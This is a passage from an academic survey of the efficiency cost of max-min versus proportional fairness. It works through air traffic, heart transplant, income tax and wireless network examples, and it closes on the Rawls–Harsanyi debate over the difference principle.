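Later air traffic studies mostly define fairness in other ways. Montlaur and Delgado (2020), in *Flight and passenger efficiency-fairness trade-off for ATFM delay assignment*, also calculate a price of fairness, using a model of arrivals at Paris Charles de Gaulle. They treat the allocation closest to rationing by schedule as the fairest, whereas Bertsimas and colleagues use rationing by schedule as the baseline for measuring each airline's gains. A schedule that saves every airline the same amount is max-min fair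 in Bertsimas and colleagues' study, but may count as unfair in Montlaur and Delgado's because it changes the order of flights. The two studies' prices are therefore not comparable. Among the earlier models that Montlaur and Delgado review, one by Jacquillat and Vaze is closer to max-min fairness. It first reduces the largest average displacement per flight that any airline suffers, then the second largest, and so on.

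### Allocating donated hearts

*Proportionally fair organ transplantation allocation rules* (Hasankhani and Khademi, 2022) proposes proportional fairness for transplants because other measures of fairness sacrifice many quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), and tests it on the American heart transplant system. The model and figures below come from an earlier version of the study, in *Analysis of Allocation Rules for Heart Transplantation* (Hasankhani, 2020).

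The model is a queue. Patients of class i join the waiting list at a rate λᵢ, and hearts arrive more slowly than patients, so some patients die waiting. An exact analysis of such a queue is intractable, so the model uses a fluid approximation, which replaces random arrivals with steady flows. Hearts vary in quality, and the planner assigns each level of quality to one class of patients. If class i receives hearts at a rate μᵢ, the expected utility of a patient in that class is

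Uᵢ = (1 − μᵢ/λᵢ) × (QALYs without a transplant) + (μᵢ/λᵢ) × (QALYs after a transplant).

The QALYs after a transplant depend on the patient's class and on the quality of the hearts it receives. The proportional rule maximises the sum of λᵢ log Uᵢ, so it weights each class in proportion to the number of patients who join it. Hasankhani proves that, under certain conditions, the solution divides the hearts into consecutive blocks by quality. The best block goes to the class with the best survival after a transplant, the next block to the next class, and so on.

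Hasankhani divides patients into 128 classes by health, age, blood type and whether they have a ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that supports the heart. The arrival rates come from national records for 2006 to 2014. A simulation of the waiting list gives the outcomes of each rule.

| Rule | Total, millions of quality-adjusted days | Loss against utilitarian | Lowest expected utility of any group, days | Hearts going to the sickest patients |
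|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 165.1 | 0 | 115 | 18% |
| Proportional fairness | 160.5 | 2.8% | 119 | 29% |
| Max-min fairness | 156.0 | 5.5% | 133 | 41% |
| Existing national rule | 152.4 | 7.7% | 117 | 49% |

Hasankhani rounds the price of fairness to about 2% for proportional fairness and 6% for max-min fairness. Switching from proportional to max-min fairness loses 4.5 million quality-adjusted days, or about 12,000 QALYs, and raises the lowest expected utility by 14 days. Max-min fairness loses more because it directs hearts to the sickest patients, who gain less from them. Unlike the airlines, the patient groups do not end up with equal utilities under max-min fairness, so the theorem about equal allocations did not determine in advance which rule would lose more.

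Both fair rules produce more total QALYs and a higher lowest expected utility than the existing national rule. The existing rule gives priority to medical urgency, which in this model neither produces the most QALYs nor does the most for the worst-off group. Switching from it to either fair rule would therefore have no efficiency cost.

Proportional fairness gives 56% of hearts to patients under 50, more than either the utilitarian rule (51%) or max-min fairness (38%), so it is not simply a compromise between them. On health, it falls between the two.

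The losses of 2.8% and 5.5% are far below the theoretical ceilings, which would be 83% for proportional fairness and 97% for max-min fairness with 128 players and equal best outcomes. The losses are small partly because the total includes the life patients would have had without a transplant, which no allocation rule can reduce.

The thesis gives an example with two patients and one available heart. Patient 1 will live for one year without the heart and two with it, and patient 2 will live for three years without it and five with it. A utilitarian planner gives the heart to patient 2, so the two patients live for a total of six years. Under max-min fairness and proportional fairness, the planner can use a lottery, and the choice depends on which years count as utility.

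| What counts as utility | Rule | Patient 1's chance of the heart | Total, years | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All remaining years | Proportional | 75% | 5.25 | 12.5% |
| All remaining years | Max-min | 100% | 5 | 16.7% |
| Years added by the heart | Proportional | 50% | 1.5 | 25.0% |
| Years added by the heart | Max-min | 66.7% | 1.33 | 33.3% |

The thesis works out only the first two rows. When only the added years count, the price of fairness doubles and patient 1's chance of getting the heart falls under both rules. This happens because patient 1 has the shorter life in any case, and the rules take that into account only when all remaining years count.

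To simplify the heart calculation, Hasankhani assumes that all patients live equally long without a transplant and subtracts this constant from every utility before taking logarithms. Proportional fairness depends on where zero is set, so the objective becomes proportional fairness in the QALYs that a transplant adds. The totals, however, count all QALYs after a patient joins the list, so the allocation behind the 2.8% figure only approximates proportional fairness in total QALYs.

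### Income tax and the incentive to work

In the flight and transplant models, the planner divides a fixed supply of slots or hearts. An income tax also changes how much there is to divide, because people may work less when they keep less of their pay. The economist James Mirrlees published the standard model in 1971. In it, people differ in skill, and therefore in the wage they can earn, but the government can tax only their actual earnings. People choose their hours after the government announces a tax schedule, and the government looks for the schedule whose outcome scores highest on its objective.

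Stern's *On the Specification of Models of Optimum Income Taxation* solves a version of the income tax problem in which everyone pays the same tax rate on earnings and receives the same cash grant. Each person's utility depends on consumption and leisure, and the government maximises an alpha-fair sum of these utilities. The spread of skills follows Mirrlees, and the government must also raise revenue equal to about a fifth of output, as in Britain at the time.

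Under max-min fairness, the government sets the tax rate that raises the most revenue and so pays for the largest possible grant, because the worst-off person in the model cannot earn anything and lives on the grant. Raising the rate discourages work, both because workers lose less income by taking time off and because the larger grant reduces their need to earn. Output therefore falls as the rate rises, and beyond some point the grant does too.

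How soon this happens depends on the elasticity of substitution between consumption and leisure, which measures how readily people exchange one for the other when pay changes. Stern derives a value of 0.4 from published estimates of labour supply. At that value, raising the tax rate from 50% to 80% increases the grant from 0.080 to 0.135 and reduces output from 0.260 to 0.231, in units where output would be about 0.4 if everyone worked all day. Raising the rate further to 87%, the max-min rate, adds less than 0.004 to the grant and reduces output by almost 0.014. The grant is smaller at 90% than at 87%.

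Stern did not solve the case α = 1, which is proportional fairness. The nearest objective in the paper is α = 2, which Stern preferred. The results still put limits on output under proportional fairness, because the best tax rate rises with α and output falls as the rate rises. Output at α = 1 must therefore be at least as high as at α = 2, and no higher than under the lowest feasible tax, which pays for government spending and leaves nothing for a grant. The last column of the table uses these limits.

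| Elasticity | Tax rate, α = 2 | Tax rate, max-min | Output, α = 2 | Output, max-min | Output lost by moving from proportional to max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 68% | 94% | 0.272 | 0.247 | 9–12% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 87% | 0.258 | 0.217 | 16–20% |
| 0.6 | 45% | 80% | 0.246 | 0.196 | 20–26% |
| 0.99 | 35% | 69% | 0.227 | 0.167 | 27–31% |

The lost output leaves out the value of the extra leisure, so it is not a price of fairness in the sense used so far. It does show that the comparison depends strongly on one behavioural parameter, since the output that max-min fairness gives up relative to proportional fairness more than doubles as the elasticity rises from 0.2 to 0.99. In return, at an elasticity of 0.4, max-min fairness provides a grant at least 56% larger than proportional fairness does, since the grant is 0.139 under max-min fairness and 0.089 at α = 2.

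Mirrlees solved a logarithmic case, with an elasticity of 1. Each person's utility is the logarithm of consumption plus the logarithm of leisure, and the government maximises the sum over everyone. Stern reports that the person with median skill then faces a marginal tax rate of 20% to 22% on an additional pound of earnings. Anthony Atkinson applied the max-min objective to the same model in the early 1970s and found a rate of around 50% for the median person. With a flat-rate tax and no other need for revenue, Atkinson's max-min rate was 64%.

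Whether Mirrlees's planner is proportionally fair depends on how we measure utility. If utility is consumption multiplied by leisure, the planner maximises the sum of the logarithms of utilities, which is proportional fairness. If utility is already the sum of the two logarithms, as Mirrlees defined it, the same planner with the same tax schedule is utilitarian, and the price of fairness is zero by definition. Max-min fairness avoids this ambiguity. Stern notes that it selects the same policy when the same increasing transformation is applied to everyone's utility.

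The assumed spread of skills also has a large effect on the best flat tax rate. With an elasticity of 0.4, no other need for revenue and α = 0 (no special concern for equality), the best rate is about 22%. With the much wider spread of skills that Mirrlees considered unrealistic, it rises to 62%, which is higher than the 48% that a planner with α = 2 would choose under the narrower spread.

At an elasticity of zero, people want consumption and leisure in fixed proportions, and the two fair rules give the same result. Stern proves that the best income tax is then 100% for utilitarian and inequality-averse planners alike, and everyone ends up with the same consumption and leisure. Fairness therefore doesn't reduce total utility among the outcomes that an income tax can achieve.

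If the government could observe skill directly, the utilitarian planner would make the most skilled people work all day and let the least skilled 32% not work at all. The equal outcome has 11.1% less total utility than this arrangement. Excluding an allocation as infeasible because people would respond to it by working less can therefore remove a loss from the calculation.

The kind of tax schedule the planner may use has a similar influence. In *Optimal Income Taxation*, Heathcote and Tsujiyama (2021) calibrate a model to the United States and find that marginal rates rise with income in the optimal schedule. They also find that a schedule based on a power function does better than a flat rate with a grant, the only form Stern allows. With more schedules to choose from, the government might lose a different amount of output when it raises the lowest incomes, so Stern's percentages may not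 apply to a modern tax system.

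## Simulations and measurements in wireless networks

Wireless networks have used versions of both rules, so engineers have measured the difference between them as well as calculated it. The players are devices sharing a radio channel, and each player's utility is its throughput, the amount of data it sends or receives per second. In one test with a fast and a slow device on the same Wi-Fi channel, moving from max-min towards proportional fairness doubled their total throughput.

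### One slow device on a Wi-Fi channel

Devices on a Wi-Fi channel take turns because simultaneous transmissions interfere with each other. A device with data to send waits until the channel is quiet, then for a further random time, and transmits if no other device has started first. In the long run, devices that always have data to send get the same number of turns, and if all packets are the same size, they also send the same amount of data.

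However, turns can differ greatly in length. Under 802.11b, an early Wi-Fi standard, a device with a good signal sends at 11 Mbit/s, while one far from the access point drops to 5.5, 2 or 1 Mbit/s so that its data still get through. A packet sent at 1 Mbit/s occupies the channel eleven times as long as one sent at 11 Mbit/s.

Suppose that one device of each kind shares the channel, and ignore overhead. Their throughputs must satisfy

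u₁/11 + u₂ ≤ 1,

which is the hospital's lottery from the section on unequal best outcomes, with L = 11.

| Rule | Fast device's airtime | Fast device, Mbit/s | Slow device, Mbit/s | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fast device sends (utilitarian) | 100% | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Equal airtime (proportional fairness) | 50% | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 45.5% |
| Equal throughput (max-min fairness) | 8.3% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 | 83.3% |

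Equal airtime is proportionally fair because airtime is the shared resource here, and proportional fairness divides it equally among the devices. Switching from equal throughput to equal airtime multiplies the fast device's throughput by six and reduces the slow device's by 45%.

For any number of devices, the total throughput under equal airtime is the ordinary average of their rates. Under equal throughput, the total is the harmonic mean, which is the number of devices divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their rates. The harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so max-min fairness never carries more data than proportional fairness on a single shared channel. The two totals are equal only when all devices have the same rate.

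A single slow device reduces total throughput by a smaller share in a larger group. If nine devices send at 11 Mbit/s and one at 1 Mbit/s, the total is 10 Mbit/s under equal airtime and 5.5 Mbit/s under equal throughput, so the losses relative to the maximum of 11 Mbit/s fall to 9.1% and 50%. The slow device still takes up 55% of the airtime under equal throughput.

### Measurements of the anomaly

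Heusse, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Performance anomaly of 802.11b*, showed that this happens on real equipment. They placed up to four notebook computers close to an access point, so that all had good signals, and forced one to send at a lower rate. The table gives the measured throughputs in Mbit/s when the notebooks sent continuous streams without waiting for acknowledgements from the destination.

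| Notebooks | Total, all at 11 | Total, one slowed to 1 | Slow notebook | Each fast notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.45 | 1.52 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 6.49 | 2.01 | 0.74 | 0.58–0.69 |
| 4 | 6.33 | 2.28 | 0.69 | 0.47–0.63 |

With two notebooks, slowing one cut total throughput by 76%, and the notebook still sending at 11 Mbit/s got less than 1 Mbit/s of throughput. With three or four, the slow notebook got slightly more than the fast ones, so their throughputs were only approximately equal. These drops in throughput don't measure the efficiency lost to fairness, because they compare a channel with and without a slow device under the same rule.

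In another experiment, Heusse and colleagues carried one notebook around so that its signal weakened. When the notebooks used TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic and file transfers, the stationary notebook's throughput rose while the moving notebook's signal was at its worst. TCP slows down when packets go missing, so the moving notebook left part of the channel unused. The anomaly may therefore be milder in practice than in the tests that forced a low rate despite a good signal.

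### Tests of equal airtime

*Time-based Fairness Improves Performance in Multi-rate WLANs* (Tan and Guttag, 2004) compared equal throughput with equal airtime. Two devices uploading files had a combined throughput of 5.08 Mbit/s when both used the 11 Mbit/s rate, 0.78 Mbit/s when both used 1 Mbit/s, and 1.34 Mbit/s when one used each rate. Under equal airtime, each device in the mixed pair would get half of the combined throughput measured at its own rate, for a total of 2.93 Mbit/s.

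If the channel can carry at most 5.08, the price of fairness is 74% under equal throughput and 42% under equal airtime. Both are lower than in the calculation without overhead because every packet takes some time for waiting and acknowledgement, whatever its rate. This makes the fast device effectively only 6.5 times as fast as the slow one.

Tan and Guttag wrote a program for the access point to produce equal airtime on existing equipment. It keeps a balance of channel time for each device, adds to all the balances at the same rate and subtracts the time each device's packets take, in either direction. If a device has used up its balance, the access point holds back the packets addressed to it. This also slows the device's TCP uploads, because these packets include the acknowledgements that a sender needs before it sends more. When a device doesn't use its full share, the program gradually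 transfers the excess to the others.

They tested the program with two handheld computers, averaging five to ten runs of about 2,000 packets per device. The table shows how much the program raised total download throughput. The predicted gains come from applying the two averages to the throughputs that Tan and Guttag measured for pairs of devices with the same rate.

| Rates of the two devices, Mbit/s | Predicted gain in total | Measured gain in total |
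|---|---|---|
| 5.5 and 11 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 and 11 | 44% | 35% |
| 1 and 11 | 115% | 103% |

Tan and Guttag attribute the shortfall to retransmitted packets. Their program did not count the extra time these took, which slightly favoured the slower device. They also calculated that, for four devices with rates of 1, 2, 11 and 11 Mbit/s, equal airtime would raise total throughput from 1.74 to 3.18 Mbit/s but cut the slowest device's throughput from 0.44 to 0.20 Mbit/s.

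Under equal airtime, the slowest device gets as much throughput as it would if all the others were equally slow. Tan and Guttag call this the baseline property and use it to argue that equal airtime treats slow devices acceptably. Under equal throughput, the slowest device gets more than this when its neighbours are faster, because it receives some of the airtime they would have had under equal airtime.

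Equal airtime may not delay the slow device if each user has a single file to send. Suppose that both devices in the example without overhead have a file of 11 Mbit. Under equal throughput, both transfers finish after 12 seconds. Under equal airtime, the fast device finishes after 2 seconds. The slow device has lower throughput until then, but it then has the channel to itself and still finishes after 12 seconds. Accounting for transfers that end favours equal airtime in this example, whereas it favoured max-min fairness on the line networks that Massoulié and Roberts studied.

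The choice between max-min and proportional fairness matters only when the channel is busy and the devices have different rates. Tan and Guttag recorded traffic at a one-day workshop at MIT, with about 45 people in a single room. In one 90-minute session, devices sent more than 30% of the data at rates below 11 Mbit/s. But the network had ample capacity, so a different rule would have changed little. In a student residence at Dartmouth, several users often shared a nearly full access point, but the records did not show what rates they used.

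### Networks without a base station

In 2004, Radunović and Le Boudec showed in *Rate Performance Objectives of Multihop Wireless Networks* that any protocol for max-min fairness has the same problem as Wi-Fi's equal turns in a broad class of wireless networks. They studied ad hoc networks, in which devices send data directly to one another or relay it for others. If battery life is not a constraint, max-min fairness gives every flow the same long-run average rate, whatever the layout, the routes or the power limits.

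The proof uses a feature of these networks called solidarity: lowering one flow's rate slightly always makes it possible to raise any other flow's rate without lowering any third flow's. For example, the first flow can transmit for a little less time and leave that time to the other. If two flows had different rates under max-min fairness, the faster one could be slowed slightly to raise the slower one's rate. The allocation would then not have been max-min fair, so all the rates must be equal.

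Every flow's rate therefore depends on the worst-placed flow. If one sender is almost out of range of its receiver, every flow gets a rate close to zero.

Because the rates are equal, Shum and Sung's theorem implies that max-min fairness cannot give a larger total rate than proportional fairness. Tang, Wang and Low did find a larger total under max-min fairness, but in a wired network. Wired networks can lack solidarity, because a flow already limited by one link cannot use capacity that another flow frees elsewhere.

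The result has exceptions in wireless networks too. Airtime cannot be shifted between two groups of devices that are out of each other's radio range, so their rates can differ. Solidarity also fails when battery limits are tight, because a device without energy to transmit cannot use extra airtime. Radunović and Le Boudec found that the utilitarian, proportional and max-min rules produce almost the same rates when batteries are the main constraint.

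They also simulated small random networks to measure the losses. Each had 12 devices in a square 100 metres across, with six sending data to the other six. They used a computer to choose the powers, the timing and one of two routes for each flow, based on complete information about the network. At high power limits, the utilitarian rule gave the whole network to a single flow. As the power limit rose, proportional fairness kept a roughly constant share of the utilitarian total, up to ten times the share kept by max-min fairness. Where the ratio was ten, max-min fairness must have lost at least 90% of the utilitarian total.

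Other members of the alpha-fair family did not offer a better compromise. At high power, the rule with α = 0.5 was nearly as unfair as the utilitarian rule, and the rule with α = 2 was nearly as inefficient as max-min fairness. The hospital's lottery showed the same pattern.

Radunović and Le Boudec recommend proportional fairness for designing and judging such networks, including a redesigned Wi-Fi. Another reason they give is that proportional fairness is scale-invariant. Engineers sometimes multiply a flow's rate by the distance it covers, to give credit for long-distance traffic, and this changes the max-min fair allocation but not the proportionally fair one. Their results were similar when they clustered the devices or placed a base station in the middle. With randomly varying signals, the calculation was feasible only for networks with two flows.

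### Scheduling by changing channels

In mobile phone networks, signals vary from moment to moment as people move and reflected waves reinforce or cancel each other. A base station can increase the total data rate by serving each phone when its signal is good. Always serving the phone with the highest possible rate gives the largest total, but distant phones get almost nothing.

The proportional fair scheduler compares each phone with its own record instead. In every short time slot, the base station works out

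(rate the phone could have now) / (its average throughput so far)

and serves the phone with the highest ratio. This is the percentage test applied one slot at a time, because the ratio is proportional to the percentage by which the slot would raise the phone's average. The average gives more weight to recent slots, so it falls while a phone waits. The phone's ratio therefore rises until its turn comes.

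Suppose a near phone can receive 16.5 Mbit/s in a good slot and 5.5 in a bad one, while a far phone can receive 1.5 and 0.5. Each phone's slots are equally likely to be good or bad, independently of the other phone's. Their average rates are then 11 and 1 Mbit/s, as in the Wi-Fi example.

| Rule | Near phone | Far phone | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
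| Proportional fair scheduler | 6.88 | 0.63 | 7.5 | 31.8% |
| Equal airtime, ignoring the signals | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 45.5% |
| Max-min, using the signals | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 82.4% |

If only one phone has a good slot, the proportional fair scheduler serves that phone. If both slots are good or both are bad, the ratios are equal and the phones take turns. Each phone still gets half the slots, but three quarters of them are good, so both phones gain 25% over a scheduler that ignores the signals.

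Max-min fairness gains only 6% from the same information. It must give the far phone about 94% of the slots to make the two throughputs equal, which leaves little room to choose slots by signal quality. Changing signals therefore widen the gap between the two rules in this example.

A longer averaging period lets the scheduler wait for unusually good slots, which can raise throughput, but a phone may go longer without data.

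### Power control in large antenna systems

Newer base stations can have dozens of antennas or more, an arrangement called massive MIMO. A station can combine its antennas to aim separate signals at many users at once on the same frequencies, so the planner divides transmission power among users instead of time. *Spectrum Coexistence, Network Dimensioning, and Cell-Free Architectures in 5G and 5G-Advanced*, a 2026 paper, names maximizing the total rate and max-min fairness as the two standard goals of power control in one version of this technology.

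Dividing power differs from dividing time because a user's rate, log₂(1 + signal/noise) bits per symbol, grows only logarithmically with signal strength. Suppose a station divides one unit of power between two users whose signals do not interfere. If the near user received all the power, its signal would be 1,000 times as strong as the noise. If the far user received all the power, its signal would be 10 times as strong as the noise in one case and 300 times in another.

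| Far user's best signal | Rule | Near user | Far user | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Utilitarian | 9.10 | 2.46 | 11.57 | 0 |
| 10 | Proportional | 8.21 | 3.01 | 11.22 | 3.0% |
| 10 | Max-min | 3.45 | 3.45 | 6.89 | 40.4% |
| 300 | Utilitarian | 8.97 | 7.24 | 16.21 | 0 |
| 300 | Proportional | 8.83 | 7.36 | 16.20 | 0.1% |
| 300 | Max-min | 7.86 | 7.86 | 15.71 | 3.0% |

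When the far user's signal is weak, max-min fairness gives that user 99% of the power. This raises the far user's rate by only 14% compared with proportional fairness and cuts the near user's rate by 58%. When the far user's signal is stronger, the loss under max-min fairness falls from 40.4% to 3.0%.

This may help to explain why max-min fairness remains popular in cell-free massive MIMO, where antennas spread over the whole area jointly serve every user. Most users are near some antenna, so their signals differ less in strength. *Joint Max-Min Power Control and Clustering in Cell-Free Wireless Networks* (2025) gives the simpler reason that the technology is meant to provide uniformly good service. *Massive MIMO* (2025), which compares ways of setting the power, notes that max-min fairness gives all users similar rates.

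Researchers have also recently looked for compromises between the two standard goals. Percentile optimisation, for example, maximises the combined rate of a chosen fraction of users, those with the lowest rates. This is the first step of max-min fairness when the fraction covers only one user, and the utilitarian rule when it covers everyone. *Unifying Performance and Equity via Percentile Optimization and Cell-Free Massive MIMO* (2026) applies the idea to cell-free systems.

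Deng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving $\alpha$-Fairness in Clustered Cell-Free Networking*, use the alpha-fair family. They divide a large network into subnetworks that operate separately, and choose which users belong to each. In simulations, their method raised the lowest capacity of any subnetwork by up to 45% compared with earlier methods, while total throughput fell by 5%. Fairness here applies between subnetworks rather than users, so a user with a weak signal inside a strong subnetwork may gain nothing. The 5% loss is relative to other methods of grouping users, and does not measure the difference between proportional and max-min fairness.

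### Whether data rates are the right thing to share

All of these comparisons treat a player's data rate as its utility. In *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007), the network researcher Briscoe argued that this is a mistake whichever rule the planner applies. The paper mainly criticized practice on the wired internet, where engineers usually judge fairness by comparing the rates of flows (single transfers between two programs).

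Briscoe's first argument is that a flow's rate doesn't measure how much it benefits the user or harms others. A bit of a text message may be worth far more than a bit of video. The harm depends on how congested the network is, since sending data over an idle link takes nothing from anyone. Briscoe therefore measures harm by congestion volume, the amount of a user's data that the network has to drop or mark because of congestion. If two users send at 200 and 300 kbit/s into a link that can carry 450 kbit/s, a tenth of the data exceeds the link's capacity. After half a second, their congestion volumes are 10 and 15 kilobits.

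The second argument is that fairness between flows does not ensure fairness between people. If two users share a link and one opens nine flows while the other opens one, equal rates per flow give the first user 90% of the capacity. Max-min and proportional fairness both produce this division on a single link. A user can also take more by keeping flows open for longer, because the rules depend only on the flows present at each moment. Briscoe compares this to dividing each loaf in a refugee camp equally among the people in the queue, when one person joins every queue.

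Briscoe proposes holding users to account for the congestion they cause, added up over all their flows and over time, instead of equalizing rates. This builds on Kelly's work on pricing, which showed that users who bear the cost of congestion will choose proportionally fair rates, weighted by how much each user is willing to pay. They would choose max-min rates only if they all valued data in the same extreme way, with a very low rate worth almost as much as a very high one. Briscoe accepts that max-min fairness could make sense for sharing utility among people.

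The objection is weaker against the Wi-Fi experiments. Tan and Guttag shared airtime among devices, so a user could not gain by opening more flows, but could by bringing a second device. On a busy channel, airtime is also a reasonable measure of how much a device burdens the others. By that measure, equal throughput allows the slow device in the first example to burden the others eleven times as much as the fast one does.

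How much the measured losses matter depends on how users benefit from throughput. Doubling total throughput doubles total benefit only if every extra megabit is worth the same to whoever receives it. If each user's benefit is the logarithm of their rate, proportional fairness loses no benefit, as in Mirrlees's tax model, while max-min fairness loses some whenever it chooses different rates.

Floyd and Allman (2008) replied in *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic*, which they present as a separate viewpoint and not a rebuttal. They defend roughly equal flow rates as a workable convention for ordinary internet traffic, without claiming that it is optimal. The convention requires little of network equipment or contracts between providers, and it gives all users a reasonable chance of getting some capacity. They knew of no reports that severe congestion or intolerable unfairness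 dominated the internet, even though users could already open extra flows.

Floyd and Allman also question the alternative of charging for congestion, which would require new equipment in the network and new payments between providers. They doubt that people agree on "you get what you pay for" as a principle for sharing the internet, especially if richer users could crowd out poorer ones when capacity is short. On Briscoe's point about time, they find it acceptable for someone online for ten hours to get the same rate as someone online for ten minutes.

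They concede that equal flow rates are hard to enforce and that engineers disagree about what should count as a flow. They also report that researchers have not agreed on whether max-min or proportional fairness is the better goal when a flow crosses several congested links.

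## Whether a smaller total counts against a rule

A price of fairness of 50% counts seriously against a rule only if the planner has a reason to care about the total. Philosophers and economists argued about this in the 1970s, after Rawls published the difference principle. Critics thought it absurd to accept large losses to many people for a tiny gain to the worst-off. Rawls answered that the principle is for choosing a society's basic institutions, where such trade-offs should not come up. Some economists also doubted that anyone can add up different people's utilities.

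### Tiny gains at a large cost

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist Harsanyi attacks the difference principle with a series of examples. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle gives the drug to B, the less fortunate patient, although it would do much more good for A.

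In another example, a very expensive treatment would slightly help one person with a severe intellectual disability, but paying for it would deprive others of higher education. The difference principle requires the treatment, no matter how many people lose their education or how much they wanted it. Arrow's *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973) describes medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor.

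These examples work because max-min fairness doesn't limit how much others can lose for a given gain to the worst-off. Proportional fairness does, but the objection still partly applies to it. Suppose the antibiotic would give A 30 more years and B half a year, an untreated patient dies at once, and the doctor may hold a lottery. By the same calculation as for the hospital's lottery, max-min fairness loses 96.7% of the expected life-years and proportional fairness loses 49.2%. Anyone who thinks A should clearly get the drug will object to both rules.

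Without a lottery, max-min fairness gives the drug to A if utility means remaining years of life. One patient gets zero years either way, so the rule's second step compares what the treated patient would get, which is 30 years for A and half a year for B. Harsanyi's reading requires a different measure of utility, one that counts B as worse off because of the cancer.

Rawls defended the priority of the worst-off with Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource is not the same as using that person, and that if it were, putting a worse-off person's minor need ahead of a better-off person's urgent one would be a worse violation. Arrow had made a similar point, noting that the difference principle makes the talents of the more able serve the less able.

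### Choosing without knowing one's place

Harsanyi's argument for maximising total utility uses a thought experiment that Rawls calls the original position. People choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will be in it. Harsanyi assumes that they consider themselves equally likely to be any member and choose the rules that maximise their expected utility. Their expected utility is then the society's average utility. If the population is fixed, the rules that maximise the average also maximise the total.

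In the running example, a person with an equal chance of being either player has an expected utility of 0.625 under the utilitarian rule and 0.571 under max-min fairness. The 8.6% price of fairness is the share of expected utility this person gives up under max-min fairness.

Rawls argues that people behind the veil have no basis for assuming equal chances. They might instead use the maximin rule, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Rawls agrees that this rule is usually a bad guide, but thinks it suits a choice in which the chances are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and the other options could have intolerable outcomes.

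Harsanyi objected that maximin, as a rule for decisions, in effect treats the worst outcome as nearly certain. Someone who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a tedious one in New York because the plane to Chicago might crash. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) distinguished this rule from maximin as a principle of fairness and gave reasons for the principle that do not depend on the rule.

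Arrow showed that Harsanyi's own method can lead close to max-min fairness. Let U be some underlying measure of how well a person does, such as years of life. A person who dislikes risk may evaluate gambles with the utility −U^(−a), where a larger a means a stronger dislike. Behind the veil, this person wants to maximise

−(U₁^(−a) + … + Uₙ^(−a)),

which is the alpha-fair rule with α = 1 + a. As a grows, the choice approaches the max-min allocation.

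If people evaluate gambles in this way, the alpha-fair allocation has the largest total of the utilities Harsanyi wants to add up, so its price of fairness is zero when measured in those utilities. It may still be large when measured in life-years. Harsanyi's argument therefore counts against a fair rule only if the planner's numbers already reflect how people feel about risk, and years, minutes and dollars do not do that by themselves. Rawls suggests that aversion to risk in the original position might be strong enough to make the two principles nearly the same in practice.

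Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two sides hold different ideals, and that neither made a technical mistake about decisions under uncertainty. Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances expresses an ideal of impersonality, while Rawls's refusal to use probabilities expresses ideals of autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. On this view, calculating expected utility cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to calculate it.

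### Rawls's reply

Rawls considers a version of the objection in *A Theory of Justice*. Under the difference principle, an extra billion dollars for the better-off could be just if the worst-off gained a penny from it, and unjust if they lost a penny. Rawls grants that this seems extraordinary. Proportional fairness weighs percentage changes, so it would give little weight to the penny, which is only 0.0001% of an income of $10,000.

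Rawls answers that real societies do not face this choice. They choose between whole systems of institutions and cannot shift arbitrary amounts of money from one person to another. Those systems must already secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Within them, higher rewards for some presumably pay for training or meet the needs of organisations, which helps everyone else too. Open competition and a growing supply of educated people tend to reduce large disparities, although Rawls admits that nothing guarantees the disparities will be small.

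The reply depends on facts about how societies work, and Rawls sees nothing wrong with that. When critics say that the utilitarian principle could justify slavery, utilitarians also rely on such facts, answering that slavery does not produce the most happiness.

The difference principle also compares people by their primary goods, things anyone needs whatever their plans. *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice* (Shenoy and Martin, 1983) quotes Rawls's list of liberties, powers and opportunities, and income and wealth, to which he later adds self-respect. Rawls classes health as a natural good, which institutions control less directly, so the principle would not rank Harsanyi's two patients by their illnesses.

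In 1974 Rawls responded to Harsanyi's examples by saying that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell a doctor how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this defence inept, because a country must also decide whether its medical resources should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. He asked at what number of people one morality would replace another.

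Harsanyi is right that the scale of a decision cannot matter by itself. But Rawls's distinction also depends on the kind of decision, and allocating donor hearts remains the same kind of decision when the rule is national. Most of the planners discussed so far make allocations of the kind that Rawls excluded from his principle, so if they adopt max-min fairness, they need a reason other than his for accepting the smaller total.

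### Chain connection and close-knitness

Rawls describes two conditions under which the difference principle benefits everyone in one sense. Both concern the lifetime prospects of people in different social positions.

- Prospects are chain-connected if any advantage that raises the prospects of the lowest position also raises those of every position in between. For example, if higher rewards for entrepreneurs help unskilled workers, they also help semi-skilled workers.
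- Prospects are close-knit if nobody's prospects can rise or fall without a change, up or down, in everybody else's.

Rawls's diagram starts from equality and shows what happens as the prospects of the best-off rise. At first the worst-off also gain, as does everyone in between under chain connection, so the total rises. The difference principle selects the point where the prospects of the worst-off peak. Rawls notes that the average may keep rising after that, and that the principle rules out this further gain.

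The price of fairness comes entirely from the part of the diagram beyond the peak, where further gains to others make the worst-off worse off. Chain connection, as Rawls defines it, does not apply to such changes, so it does not limit the loss in the total. Close-knitness does not limit it either, because it requires only that the prospects of the worst-off change, and a very small fall is enough.

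The following example satisfies both conditions. A society of three equal groups can choose any outcome in the table, or any point on the straight lines between neighbouring columns. The figures are lifetime prospects on a common scale.

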